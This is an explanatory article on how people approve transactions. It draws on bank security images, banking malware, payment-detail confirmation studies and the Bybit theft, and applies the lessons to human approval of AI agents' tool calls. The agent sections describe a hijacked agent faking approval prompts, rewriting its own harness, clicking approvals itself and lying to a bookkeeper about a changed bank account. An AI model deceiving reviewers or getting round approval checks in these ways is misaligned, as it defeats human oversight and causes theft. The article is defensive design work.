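FIDO Alliance also points out that when an authenticator has its own protected display, the user doesn't need to know the difference between a normal and a secure screen, because only a confirmation on the secure one triggers the signature. The standard's protection against fake websites doesn't rely on users noticing a difference either, because the authenticator keeps a separate key for each site and selects it automatically. A shopper on "nocommerce.com" therefore cannot accidentally sign with the key for "ecommerce.com".

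### Bank customers and missing security indicators

Designs that do rely on users noticing a problem have a poor record. In the 2000s, several banks asked customers to choose a picture, which the bank's website displayed above the password box at every login. Customers were supposed to stop if the picture was missing. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 67 customers of one bank. Of these, 28 used their own accounts, and the other 39 played a doctor with a test account. The instructions for 20 of the 39 stressed protecting the password.

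Each participant completed five small banking tasks alone on a laptop, where software altered the bank's pages during the last three. In the third task, it removed the "https" and lock icon that indicate an encrypted connection. In the fourth, it also replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. In the fifth, it replaced the password page with a browser warning that recommended closing the site. The researchers left out participants whose behaviour they could not confirm, so the totals shrink slightly from one task to the next.

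| What changed | All who entered their password | Own-account users who did |
|---|---|---|
| No signs of encryption | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Security picture missing | 58 of 60 (97%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 (53%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The warning page did best, but the study cannot rank the three indicators because everyone did the tasks in the same order, and two earlier clues may have made people suspicious by the time they reached that page. Participants using their own accounts behaved significantly more securely than the role players, while the added security instructions made no significant difference. One participant went past the warning page because the correct picture had appeared, so an indicator meant to protect customers gave this participant a reason to ignore a better indicator.

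Most participants were students at one university, and people doing tasks for researchers may continue where they would otherwise stop. Three recruits refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, and they may have been among the most careful. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, avoided some of these problems by recruiting 482 people online in 2013. Most of them logged in to an invented bank from their own computers five times over at least five days. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture, and 352 people (73%) entered their password.

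That is better than the 92% in the earlier study, although no real account was at risk. Making the picture nine times larger didn't help. A blinking picture reduced the share who entered their password from 75% to 57%, but Lee and Bauer compared eleven variants with the standard version, and chance could easily produce one difference that large. Only 7.5% of people with the standard picture agreed that they had not looked at it before typing their password, yet three quarters of them typed it when the picture was gone. Many may have believed the maintenance notice.

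Lee and Bauer describe an earlier experiment in which about 60% of computer science students detected a fake login page. Those students could earn bonus marks for spotting attacks, and the researchers excluded the 26% who made no effort. Ordinary users have no such incentive, and an attacker can always supply an excuse for a missing picture. A trusted display that anyone can imitate protects only people who can recognize the imitation and act on it, and in both studies of bank logins only a minority of participants stopped when the picture was missing.

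### Agents that share a window with the user

An agent in a chat window usually writes in the same area where the approval prompt appears, so it can format a message to look like a system notice, with a heading such as "Security check passed". In a terminal, the text window in which programmers run commands, a program's output can include control codes that move the cursor, change colours or erase earlier lines. Unless the software running the agent filters out these codes, the output could draw a copy of the approval prompt or erase part of the real one. This is the same problem as the fake login box. A special badge or border on the genuine prompt would probably give little protection to people who overlook a missing bank picture.

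The Windows and FIDO designs suggest a better defence, in which the software accepts approval only through a control that the agent cannot operate, and binds that approval to the pending tool call. A fake prompt then gains the agent nothing unless it asks for a password or another secret. If the software instead accepts a typed "yes" in the conversation, the agent can get approval with a fake prompt. An agent that controls the mouse could click the approval button itself, so the button needs to be on another device or on a desktop that the agent cannot reach.

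This protection should be easier to provide for agents than it was for phones. Android's designers needed special hardware because they had to assume the kernel might be compromised. The software that runs an agent already sits between the model and the screen, so it can reserve part of the window for its own prompts. This works only if the agent cannot change that software. An agent with unrestricted access to the command line may be able to rewrite the program that displays its prompts, which would give it much the same power as malware.

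Other assumptions behind the older designs fail for agents. Someone who confirms a bank transfer through FIDO has usually just entered it, and can compare the screen with what they meant to do. A bookkeeper who only asked an agent to pay an invoice may have nothing to compare the account number with, because the agent found it. An agent can also request approval dozens of times for one task, whereas a user logs in once a session.

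People also expect an agent to explain its actions, but they don't expect this of a stray program on their computer. Just before the genuine prompt appears, a hijacked agent could write, "Brandt Paper has changed banks, so the account now ends in 9042." The prompt would then correctly show the account that would receive the payment, on a display the agent cannot alter, and the bookkeeper would see the number they expected. To catch the theft, they would need the supplier's account number from a source the agent had not written, such as the firm's own list of bank accounts.

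## Online banking on infected computers

Online banks have long had to collect approvals through screens that an attacker may control. Some customers' computers are infected with man-in-the-browser malware, which runs in the web browser and changes both what the user sees and what the browser sends. Suppose the bookkeeper pays Brandt Paper through the bank's website, without an agent. The bookkeeper types the account number ending 3187, and the malware replaces it with one ending 9042 as the form leaves the browser. The bank sends back a page showing the account ending 9042, but the malware changes the number back to the one ending 3187 before the page appears.

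An encrypted connection doesn't stop the malware, which changes the payment before the browser encrypts it and changes the bank's reply after the browser decrypts it. In *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen note that encryption can protect data crossing the internet, but that attackers also work on the customer's computer. A login code doesn't help either, because it only shows that the real customer is logging in, and the malware waits until the login is over.

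Asking for a fresh code with every payment is no better if the code has no connection to the payment. Many banks gave customers a small card reader that turned an eight-digit number from the bank's website into a response code. *Designed to Fail* (Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues) points out that the eight digits were often random, so customers had no real idea what they were authorising. Some banks also had customers type the amount or the last eight digits of the payee's account number into the reader. But the instructions appeared in the browser, so malware could present the digits of the thief's account as another random number, and the customer would type them in.

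### Malware and agents compared

Like malware in a browser, a hijacked agent has the advantage of controlling both the action and the description of it. The agent can also argue with its reviewer, for example by inventing another story if the bookkeeper doubts that Brandt Paper has changed banks.

Banking malware can also deceive people with a prepared story. *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, 2017), a summary of user studies at the Technische Universität Berlin, describes a test in which people received a false demand to return a transfer. Of those tested, 44% did not recognise the demand as an attack, but only 12% sent the money, some of them under pressure from a block on their account. Accurate payment details on another device would not have protected the people who paid, because they had decided to make that payment.

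### Payment details on a second device

Banks responded by sending the details of each payment to something the malware did not control. With text messages, it works like this:

1. The bookkeeper enters the payment in the browser, and the malware changes the account number to 9042.
2. The bank receives the altered payment and holds it.
3. The bank texts the bookkeeper the account number and amount it received, along with a code that is valid only for that payment.
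4. The bookkeeper compares the text message with the invoice.
5. If they match, the bookkeeper types the code into the browser, and the bank releases the payment.

The malware can't read or change the text message, or use the code for a different payment. It succeeds only if the bookkeeper skips step 4 or gets it wrong. Other banks use a phone app, or a card reader that picks up the payment details from a flickering pattern on the computer screen and displays them. All of these methods apply the "what you see is what you sign" principle to a payment.

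European law has required this link between code and payment, which it calls dynamic linking, since 14 September 2019. Under Article 5 of the EU's technical standards for payments, the payer must be "made aware" of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to that amount and payee, and the code the bank accepts must correspond to them.

The article requires the bank to inform the payer, but it can't ensure that the payer reads the information. German banks put the duty to read it in their contracts. Haupert (2019), in *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung*, a dissertation on the security of mobile banking, quotes the terms of one savings bank, the Sparkasse Nürnberg, which require customers to check that the displayed details match the intended payment and to cancel if they don't. Haupert expects a bank to treat a deliberate failure to check as gross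 negligence and to make the customer bear the whole loss.

It is also unclear how much detail the payer must see when one approval covers many payments. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* (2018) includes a question submitted to the regulator about whether the payer needs to be made aware of every payee in a batch. The same question arises when an agent requests one approval to pay 40 invoices. A bookkeeper who sees only the total of 19,200 euros cannot detect a wrong account number in the 23rd payment.

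### The Queensland experiment

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology tested whether people make the comparison in step 4 (*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems*, 2008). They built a simulated bank and asked participants to make ten transfers, confirming each with a code from a message that also gave the payment details. In two of the ten, the message contained a different account number from the one the participant meant to pay.

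The attack succeeded in 61% of cases when it changed one digit of the eight-digit number, and in 21% when it changed five or more. The second figure matters more for theft, because a thief is unlikely to own an account whose number differs from the supplier's by a single digit. The university's announcement, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), attributed the problem to human error and the usability of the system rather than to a technical flaw. AlZomai added that banks had a responsibility to their customers too.

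According to Haupert's account, 92 people took part, but many dropped out, so only 75 reached the one-digit change and 53 the larger one. The one-digit change came first, and anyone who caught it had good reason to check later messages more carefully, which may have lowered the 21%. The participants, mostly students, knew that the study was about security, and they received emails instead of text messages. Customers thinking about their bills rather than fraud might well do worse.

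The Berlin researchers found much higher failure rates when they altered payments in the background. Rötting and colleagues report that 65% of people did not compare the account number on the phone or card reader with the intended one, and that 71% missed the fraud or noticed it only after the payment. This was a small laboratory study, with 25 participants by Haupert's count, and each faced three different attacks. Participants complained about the length of international account numbers, which have 22 characters in Germany, and said time pressure led them to neglect the check.

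### A hundred customers and a false confirmation page

Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, tested an attack that exploits how customers check payment details. Many banks repeat these details on the web page where the customer enters the code. An infected browser controls that page, so a customer who checks the details on the phone against it is comparing the bank's information with the attacker's.

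The participants were 100 employees of a German IT company who used online banking privately. They believed they were evaluating how easy different confirmation methods were to use. Each sat alone in a room and paid two invoices through a website modelled on those of the German savings banks. Nobody interfered with the first payment, which used a confirmation method other than the participant's own. For the second, participants used the method they had with their own bank, and a malicious browser extension replaced the payee's account number with a thief's, which differed in 16 of 22 characters. The confirmation page and the phone or card reader then both displayed the thief's number.

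The attack fooled 82 of the 100 participants. This count excludes those who cancelled the payment and those who approved it but mentioned a discrepancy afterwards, so the unsafe approval rate was at least 82%.

Haupert's dissertation breaks down the result by whether participants opened the invoice while confirming a payment:

| Opened the invoice while confirming | Participants | Missed the attack |
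|---|---|---|
| Neither payment | 57 | 56 (98%) |
| First payment only | 24 | 21 (88%) |
| Second payment only | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| Both payments | 11 | 2 (18%) |

During the attacked payment, 77 of the 81 people who did not open the invoice missed the attack, compared with 5 of the 19 who opened it. Part of this difference may arise because some people noticed an odd number first and then opened the invoice to check it. Opening the invoice also doesn't prove that a person compared the account number, because they may have looked only at the amount, which the attack did not change.

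The 24 people who opened the invoice for the first payment but not the second were evidently willing to check. Of the 21 who missed the attack, 19 said afterwards that they had verified the second payment. They had most likely compared the account number on their phone or card reader with the one on the confirmation page, seen that they matched, and approved the payment. Both displays showed the account that would receive the money, but neither showed whether it was the supplier's.

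The experiment can't show how much of the change in behaviour the confirmation page caused. The payment without details on that page was also the first one, and it used a less familiar method. People may have relaxed by the second payment, and no comparison group made that payment without the repeated details. Participants also weren't risking their own money, which may have made them careless. But most of them worked in IT, and Haupert regards them as a best case.

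IT staff did better than their colleagues here, unlike the technical experts in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The attack fooled 77% of the 74 people in IT jobs and 96% of the other 26. Years of experience with online banking made no significant difference, but experience with several confirmation methods did, perhaps because people reread the security instructions whenever they switch.

### How the layout affected checking

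The attack fooled 92% of the people who confirmed payments by text message, 77% of those who used a card reader and 67% of those who used an app. The text message put everything on one line, with the code at the end. The card reader showed the payment details one after another on a small screen, and anyone who skipped past the account number had to start again to see it. The app set out the details in a table, which Haupert thinks made the account number easier to take in.

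That is plausible, but participants used the method they already had with their own bank, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Haupert found the same pattern among the technical staff alone, which rules out one such difference. Even with the best layout, two thirds of participants missed the attack.

The code itself may be part of the problem. Customers need it to finish a payment and can finish without reading anything else, so it looks like the security feature, even though the payment details beside it provide the protection. Apple's phone software made this worse by offering to insert codes from text messages automatically. Haupert found that the suggestion showed the amount but not the payee, so a customer could approve a payment to the wrong account without opening the message. Haupert recommends replacing the code with two buttons, "Confirm" and "Cancel", shown with the payment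 details.

### Why banks repeated the details

Haupert asked the German banking associations why their members repeated the payment details on a page that malware could alter. The savings banks' association agreed that customers should check the details against the original document, but said that some ways of entering a payment, such as photographing an invoice, made a simple comparison difficult. Haupert rejects this, since a customer who photographs an invoice still has the invoice. In April 2019, the Sparkasse Nürnberg hid the details from customers with card readers but showed them to customers who used text messages or the app.

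Customers understandably trusted the page, because their own bank had put the information they were supposed to check on it. The cooperative banks' association described this practice as a coordination problem between the people responsible for security and those who built the page, and said its members planned to remove the details. The private banks' association saw no need to act.

Automating the comparison doesn't solve this problem. *Display Security for Online Transactions*, by Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, proposes that the customer photograph the payment details on the computer screen. The phone would turn the photograph into text and compare it with the bank's message, so the customer wouldn't have to compare long numbers. In a trial with 12 people, 49 of 60 photographs produced usable text. The scheme would catch malware that displays the correct account number and sends a different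 one, but not the attack by Haupert and Gabert, in which the screen and the bank's message contain the same wrong number. The phone would then report a match, which would probably make the customer feel safer.

### A card reader under the computer's control

A second device protects the customer only while the infected computer can't control it. A Dutch bank, ABN AMRO, gave its customers a card reader with a screen and keypad that could be connected to the computer by a USB cable. The connection saved people from copying codes and let the reader display whole sentences. Blom and colleagues took the system apart and found that a normal payment worked as follows:

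1. The customer enters their PIN on the reader.
2. The computer sends the reader the text to display and a number to include in the signature.
3. The reader displays the text, and the customer presses "OK".
4. The reader tells the computer that the customer has pressed "OK".
5. The computer tells the reader to have the bank card sign the payment.

Step 5 let the computer control when the card signed. Malware could send the step 5 command straight after step 2, without waiting for the customer, and the card would sign. The command also cleared the reader's screen, so the payment details appeared for less than a second. The customer still had to enter the PIN, but did so before any details appeared. The researchers carried out the attack in a real banking session.

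Blom and colleagues suspect that the flaw came from a feature for long messages. When a message took up several screens, "OK" could mean "show me the next part" as well as "sign this". The reader could not tell which was meant, so the computer had to determine it. Changing the computer's software could not fix this, because the malware could bypass it. The manufacturer developed a new reader, which the bank planned to distribute during 2012, but millions of the old ones were already in use.

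The reader had another weakness even when it worked as intended. For a payment, its screen showed the number of transfers and the total, for example one transfer of 123 euros, but not the payee. If malware changed only the account number, the message would still have been correct, and even a careful customer would have pressed "OK". Today's European rule addresses this gap by requiring the payer to be aware of the payee.

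The readers that pick up a flickering pattern from the screen avoid the USB problem because they can only receive data. The customer has to type the resulting code into the computer, which is less convenient, but the computer can't send the reader a command and get a signature back.

Mobile banking removed the separation when some banks let customers start and confirm a payment on the same phone. *PhotoTAN banking on mobile devices is not secure* (2016), an announcement by FAU, the university in Erlangen where Haupert worked, describes how its researchers broke three banks' versions of one such method. Haupert considered the method safe in principle when it involved two devices. On a single phone, the researchers displayed a transfer of ten cents to the tax office while sending 13 euros to a private account, according to the German science news service idw.

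An approval system for agents can fail the same way as the Dutch card reader. If the reviewer's click goes back to the agent, and the agent then tells the payment service to proceed, a hijacked agent can tell the service to proceed without a click. To prevent this, the software that collects the approval has to release the payment itself.

### Typing the payment into the trusted device

With all these methods, the customer checks a payment that has already passed through an untrusted computer. Kiljan and colleagues propose that the customer instead enter the account number and amount on the trusted device, a scheme they call "what you enter is what you sign".

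The device shares a secret key with the bank. It uses the key to calculate a check value from the account number, the amount and a counter that prevents anyone from using the same code twice. It packs the payment and the check value into one code, such as "swpy-58n6-gnuz-q3gq", which the customer types into the computer. The bank unpacks the code, repeats the calculation and rejects the payment if the check values differ. Malware can see the code, but it can't replace the account number without the key.

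In the Dutch example that Kiljan and colleagues work through, the code has 16 characters because it must hold 80 bits and each character carries 5. The account number takes 30 bits, since the bank can reconstruct the rest of the account details. The amount takes 27 bits and the check value 23. An attacker has about a one in 8.4 million chance of guessing the check value on each attempt, and the bank can block further attempts after a few failures.

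The customer no longer has to compare anything but has more to type. They need a device with a keyboard for letters as well as digits, and must copy 16 characters for every payment. The short code works only for payments within one country and below a million euros. Longer account details or a stronger check value would require a longer code.

When an agent prepares the payments, a bookkeeper who types every account number and amount does much of the work the agent was supposed to take over. Typing makes more sense for a few important values, such as a new supplier's account number. Haupert suggests a similar compromise for saved payees, in which the bank fills in most of the account number and the customer types the rest. This saves typing, but the customer still has to check a document that contains the number.

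### Something independent to compare with

Typing the values protects them only from the moment the customer enters them. If the invoice shows a false account number, the customer will type it into the trusted device and the bank will receive it. Haupert describes how malware could find and replace account numbers in PDF invoices, which is easy because the numbers have a fixed format. Someone who controls the customer's mailbox could do the same without infecting the computer. A customer who then compared the phone with the invoice, as the bank instructs, would see matching numbers.

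Saved payees create a similar problem. When the customer selects "Brandt Paper" from a list on the bank's website, the browser fills in the account number, and malware can change it. The bank's message accurately shows that the money will go to an account ending 9042, but the customer may no longer have a document to check this against and would then have to remember whether it is right.

The bookkeeper who supervises an agent is often in this position, because the agent took the account number from an emailed invoice that an attacker may have written. Opening the invoice would have exposed the attack in Haupert and Gabert's experiment, but if the attacker wrote the invoice, it will show the same false number. The firm's list of bank accounts helps only if the agent can't edit it. Otherwise the bookkeeper needs to get the account number from another source, such as a contract signed before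 the invoice arrived or a call to a phone number the firm already had.

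## The Bybit theft and unreadable signing requests

Comparing two screens works only if the person can understand both. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about 1.5 billion dollars after several people approved what a web page presented as a routine transfer. Like the bank customers with card readers, they signed with separate devices that had their own screens. Those devices had received a different transaction from the one shown on the web page. The attackers could not alter what the devices displayed, but few people could have understood it.

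### How three people approved the takeover

A cryptocurrency wallet is software or a device that holds a private key, a secret number that controls someone's coins. To make a payment, the wallet signs a transaction with the key. The network carries out any transaction with a valid signature, and no bank can reverse it.

A company with large holdings can use multiple-signature approval so that one stolen key or one dishonest employee isn't enough to empty its wallet. A program on the blockchain (the network's shared public ledger) controls the coins and releases them only after a set number of people have signed. Bybit's wallet needed three signatures, and Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) counts six people who could give them. Signers often keep their keys on a signing device, a small gadget that connects to a computer, displays each transaction and signs it when the holder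 presses a button. The key stays on the device, out of reach of malware on the computer.

Bybit's wallet came from a company called Safe, which also ran the web page where signers reviewed transactions. North Korean hackers got into a Safe developer's computer and altered the code of that page. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from the altered code how the approvals must have gone:

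1. The page displayed the transfer that Bybit intended to make.
2. When a signer clicked to sign it, the page sent a different transaction to the signing device.
3. The signer approved the transaction on the device, which produced a valid signature for it.
4. The page put the original transfer back on display and passed it on, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
5. With three signatures collected, the attackers submitted the substituted transaction. It replaced the program controlling the wallet with one of their own, which they used to take the coins.

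The last signer was Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. According to the security firm CertiK, Zhou said that the web address was genuine and the transaction on the page looked correct, but that he approved it without verifying the data on his signing device.

Binding each signature to a specific transaction did not prevent the theft, because the signatures were valid for the substituted transaction. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) compares this kind of binding with Europe's dynamic linking rule for bank payments.

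### What the devices displayed

Accounts of what the signers saw on their devices are reconstructions, and what a device shows depends on its model. Some devices support EIP-712, a format that divides the data into labelled fields. Rivas and colleagues illustrated this with a Trezor Model T, a signing device, and with MetaMask, a browser wallet. Other devices cannot break down such a request. Zhou used a Ledger device, and Curvegrid notes that Ledger's basic models could not decode this kind of transaction into readable details.

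On a device with labelled fields, an ordinary transfer of ether, the main currency of the Ethereum network, would have differed from the substituted transaction as follows:

| Field | Ordinary transfer | Substituted transaction |
|---|---|---|
| to | Address of the receiving wallet | Address of the attackers' program |
| value | Amount of ether, as a very long whole number | 0 |
| data | Empty | A long string beginning `0xa9059cbb` |
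| operation | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters most, though the screen would have displayed it only as a digit. Operation 0 sends something from the wallet to another address. Operation 1, known as a delegate call, runs the program at that address and lets it change the wallet's own settings, including which program controls the coins.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) concludes that most users would have found the change nearly impossible to detect. Most users would have found it nearly impossible to understand, but they could have noticed a mismatch without knowing what a delegate call was. A signer who expected to send ether to another Bybit wallet could have seen that the device showed a different address from the web page and an amount of zero.

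Even these clues were ambiguous. When a wallet sends tokens, which are currencies managed by programs on the network, the main amount is also zero because the real amount is inside the data. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had made a legitimate token transfer with a delegate call on 14 January, so an experienced signer might have recognised the pattern and approved it. The attackers had also named their function "transfer", so anyone who decoded the data would have seen what looked like a transfer of zero tokens. They would have had to examine the attackers' program to learn that it changed the wallet's settings.

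### Three signers and one web page

On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) said that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. This suspicion was reasonable because, four months earlier, attackers had stolen about $50 million from another firm, Radiant Capital, by infecting several developers' computers.

*Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (The Block, 2025) reported on 26 February that an interim report by the security firm Sygnia had traced the attack to Safe. *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* (DL News) reported that Sygnia had so far found no compromise of Bybit's own systems.

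The correction changes what Bybit could have done about the theft. An uninfected computer would have loaded the same altered page, and the attackers had to alter it only once to deceive every signer. Protecting each computer better would have made the theft harder only if the attackers had needed to infect all three signers' computers.

Requiring several approvals helps when the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose each of three signers would miss a false transaction 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if they all rely on the same false page, none of them can see anything wrong, so they will all miss it every time, no matter how many signers there are.

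Bybit's signers had a second source of information besides the page, because each signing device received the substituted transaction. If even one of the three signers had looked at the device and refused, the attackers would have been missing a signature. Requiring multiple approvals therefore still had some value, but only if someone used the device to check the page.

A firm can easily make the same mistake with an agent. If the bookkeeper and the owner must both approve payments above 10,000 euros, but both read the agent's summary, the second approval protects against a dishonest bookkeeper but adds very little protection against a false summary from the agent. Software checks can also share a false source. According to CertiK, neither examining the page nor simulating the transaction (computing its effects in advance) revealed the attack at Radiant. A simulation doesn't help if it tests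 the harmless transaction shown on the page instead of the one being sent to the device.

### Blind signing and clear signing

Blind signing means approving data that one cannot interpret. With the alternative, clear signing, the device decodes the transaction and displays its meaning in plain language. The same payment can therefore look very different on different devices. The raw data and hash below come from *Convert EVM calldata to human-readable output using ERC-7730 descriptors*, the PyPI page for a decoding tool. The decoded fields assume a token divisible to 18 decimal places.

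| Form | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Raw data | `0xa9059cbb0000000000000000000000004675c7e5baafbffbca748158becba61ef3b0a2630000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000de0b6b3a7640000` |
| Hash | `0x812cee5d9cc7461c04bbcd7b70af9c28b243ac5d74d3453b008b93b7dac69985` |
| Decoded fields | Action: Send. Amount: 1 token. To: `0x4675c7e5baafbffbca748158becba61ef3b0a263` |

The raw data contains the whole instruction. The first eight characters after "0x" identify the function, the next block holds the recipient's address, and the last block holds the amount. A person could decode it with a manual, but is unlikely to do so for every payment.

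The hash, a fingerprint of the data, does not reveal the amount or the recipient, so it is useful only to someone who has the correct hash from another source. This hash also leaves out which token the payment uses, because that is in another part of the transaction.

Only the decoded fields let a person judge the payment directly. Ledger's *Clear-signing* (2022) acknowledges that raw data also satisfies "what you see is what you sign", even if the signer can't understand what's on the screen. A display can therefore be accurate and complete but still leave the reviewer unable to recognise a bad transaction.

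Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, tested how much decoding helps. People who had used cryptocurrency wallets judged six simulated requests. One group had an ordinary wallet screen, while the other also had a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk label. Overall accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. The share of people who approved each request changed as follows:

| Request | Risk | Ordinary screen | With explanation and label |
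|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited permission to spend tokens | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |
| Logging in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Creating a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Voting in an organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Swapping tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |

In the first four rows, people approved fewer dangerous requests and more harmless ones, so the explanations did not simply make everyone more cautious. The swap is the exception, and several participants complained that they couldn't tell why a request was rated medium.

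The study reports a sample of 128 people, but its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, which add up to the 103 people in one of its statistical tests. It also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the risk label. Participants mentioned the labels more often than anything else, so some may have rejected the dangerous requests because of a red badge. One participant worried that a wrong explanation "would be worse than no explanation," but every explanation in the test came from a decoder that worked properly.

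### Who writes the decoding rules

A signing device can't decode a transaction without a rule that gives the meaning of each value. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes an open format for such rules on Ethereum, the network Bybit's wallet ran on. In its example for a token transfer, the wallet displays "Send", converts the amount into the token's usual units, and replaces the recipient's address with a name if a trusted source supplies one.

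The rule also lists the exact programs it applies to, and the wallet must check that list before using the rule. In the Bybit transaction, the attackers' function had the same name and value types as a normal token transfer, so a decoder that matched only the function would have displayed a readable but false message like "Send 0 tokens". A wallet that checks the list would find no rule for the attackers' program.

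When one transaction contains another and no rule covers the inner one, the standard permits the wallet to display a hash, which returns the signer to blind signing. A contributor to *EIP-7730*, the public discussion of the proposal, expects users to fall back on blind signing for many years, until rules cover almost every program. If so, missing rules will be too common during those years to serve as a warning. The contributor also wants wallets to distinguish a program that has no rule from one whose rule was withdrawn by reviewers because of an attack.

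A false rule is more dangerous than a missing one because it makes a bad transaction look understandable. Castillo and colleagues expect each program's developers to write its rules because they know best what the program does, but a dishonest developer can make a harmful function sound harmless. Even a rule written in good faith can display false information if it relies on a bad source. For example, the creator of a worthless token can name it "USDT", after a widely used token, and a wallet that doesn't verify the name will display it.

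The developers of the standard therefore separate writing a rule from vouching for it. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes a shared registry to which anyone may submit rules. Independent reviewers attest to the rules' accuracy, and each wallet decides which sources to trust. Ledger lists misleading or incomplete labels among the most common reasons for rejecting a submission. The registry makes signers less dependent on the web page that requests the signature, which would have been an improvement at Bybit, but they still have to trust the reviewers and whoever chose them.

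Some developers think the registry itself will become a problem. One participant in the public discussion called central registries "honeypots", since an attacker who took one over could deceive users of many wallets at once. *ERC-8283*, a proposal for an alternative registry that anyone can write to, warns that the official one could end up deciding which programs people can use. An open registry would remove that gatekeeper, but wallets would then depend entirely on reviewers' attestations to tell good rules from bad ones.

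Some transactions are also hard to describe accurately with any rule. Another developer gave the example of a program that makes a list of payments, only some of which come from the signer's own funds. Displaying the whole list would overstate what the signer is spending, while displaying only the first payment could hide most of that spending. Anyone who designs typed fields for an agent's actions will face the same difficulty, and must also prevent the agent from writing or selecting the rule.

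Adoption is under way but incomplete. Ledger, which was already promoting clear signing in 2022, handed responsibility for the standard to the Ethereum Foundation on 12 May 2026. Participants include the wallet makers Trezor and MetaMask. The standard is still officially a draft, each program needs its own rule, and each wallet has to support the format. WalletConnect, which connects wallets to applications, therefore seems too optimistic when it says the Foundation has removed every structural barrier to wider use. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing overview*, a Ledger device shows a transaction from another company's wallet in readable form only if that company has an agreement with Ledger.

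Adding a program now takes less work, though. Developers used to build a separate application for each signing device, and fewer than 200 such applications existed for Ledger devices in June 2025. With the new format, they write one file, which Trail of Bits estimates takes a few hours.

### Checking on a separate computer

Until the rules are complete, security firms recommend an independent check. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* advises signers to run a verification program on a separate, secure computer. The program calculates the transaction's hash, and the signer compares it with the hash shown on the signing device.

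The hash comparison is reliable only if it doesn't depend on the original web page. GridPlus, which sells a competing signing device, points out that the altered page could have faked a match.

If a signer at Bybit had entered the intended transfer on a clean computer, the hash it calculated would have differed from the one the device displayed, and the signer would have known to stop without understanding either transaction. But if the signer had copied the attackers' transaction onto the clean computer, the hashes would have matched. The signer therefore also has to read the decoded transaction on the clean computer and check that it is the intended one, which still requires a good decoding rule.

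Comparing hashes is tedious because each has 64 characters. People who check only the beginning and end will catch most substitutions, because any change to a transaction alters the whole hash. An attacker can get around this by trying variations of the false transaction that don't change its effect until the characters people check match. Matching eight chosen characters takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which is feasible for a computer, so the advice is to compare every character. *ERC-8213*, a proposed standard that cites the Bybit theft, would have every wallet offer to display the necessary hashes. That would make the check available on more devices, but people would still have to compare all the characters themselves.

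Trail of Bits estimates that a rigorous check takes several minutes per transaction and considers this unrealistic for ordinary users. An exchange moving a large part of its customers' money can easily spare a few minutes. But someone supervising an agent that asks for approval 40 times in an afternoon would spend two hours checking at three minutes per request, and would probably soon stop.

A firm can reduce the burden by limiting what its wallet can do. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit only needed to transfer ether and tokens, and that a simpler wallet program without delegate calls would have met that need with readable requests. The design in *Intent-Bound Authorization* requires a separate approval process to replace the wallet's program, so nobody can approve a replacement as part of an ordinary transfer. Either measure would have blocked the substituted transaction even if all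 three signers had trusted the page.

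## An approval card built from the recorded action

A cryptocurrency wallet has to decode transactions for programs its makers have never seen, so it needs a separate rule for each program. Software that runs an agent usually has an easier job, because a firm connects its agent to a limited set of tools and whoever sets up a tool knows what each of its values means. The software can therefore build the approval prompt from the tool call itself, without the agent's description.

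Kodathala and colleagues built a system that does this, called Agent Step-Up. "Step-up" is the security industry's term for requiring extra proof before a risky action. The researchers attacked their own system, compared it with weaker designs and checked its logic with a formal proof. Every reviewer in their experiments was a simple program or a language model, so the results below don't show how often a person would catch a bad action.

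### How a payment passes through the gateway

Agent Step-Up relies on a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot change. The gateway holds the credentials for the payment service and the other tools. The agent has only a token that lets it submit requests. When the firm's agent wants to pay Brandt Paper, the following happens:

1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway and may add an explanation.
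2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form.
3. It computes a digest, or hash, of the standard form.
4. The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent nothing but a reference number.
5. The bookkeeper opens the approval page on a phone. The page comes straight from the gateway, which draws a card from the stored call.
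6. The bookkeeper approves, and the phone signs a value computed from the digest, the reference number and a one-time random number.
7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call.

Step 2 is needed because people and programs can write the same instruction in many ways. Before it computes the digest, the gateway puts email addresses in lower case and follows any link in a file path to the real file. It also rejects any value that the tool does not define, and accepts only one amount per call. Otherwise an agent could send 10,000 in one field and −10,000 in another, and the two would pass a check on their total because they add up to zero.

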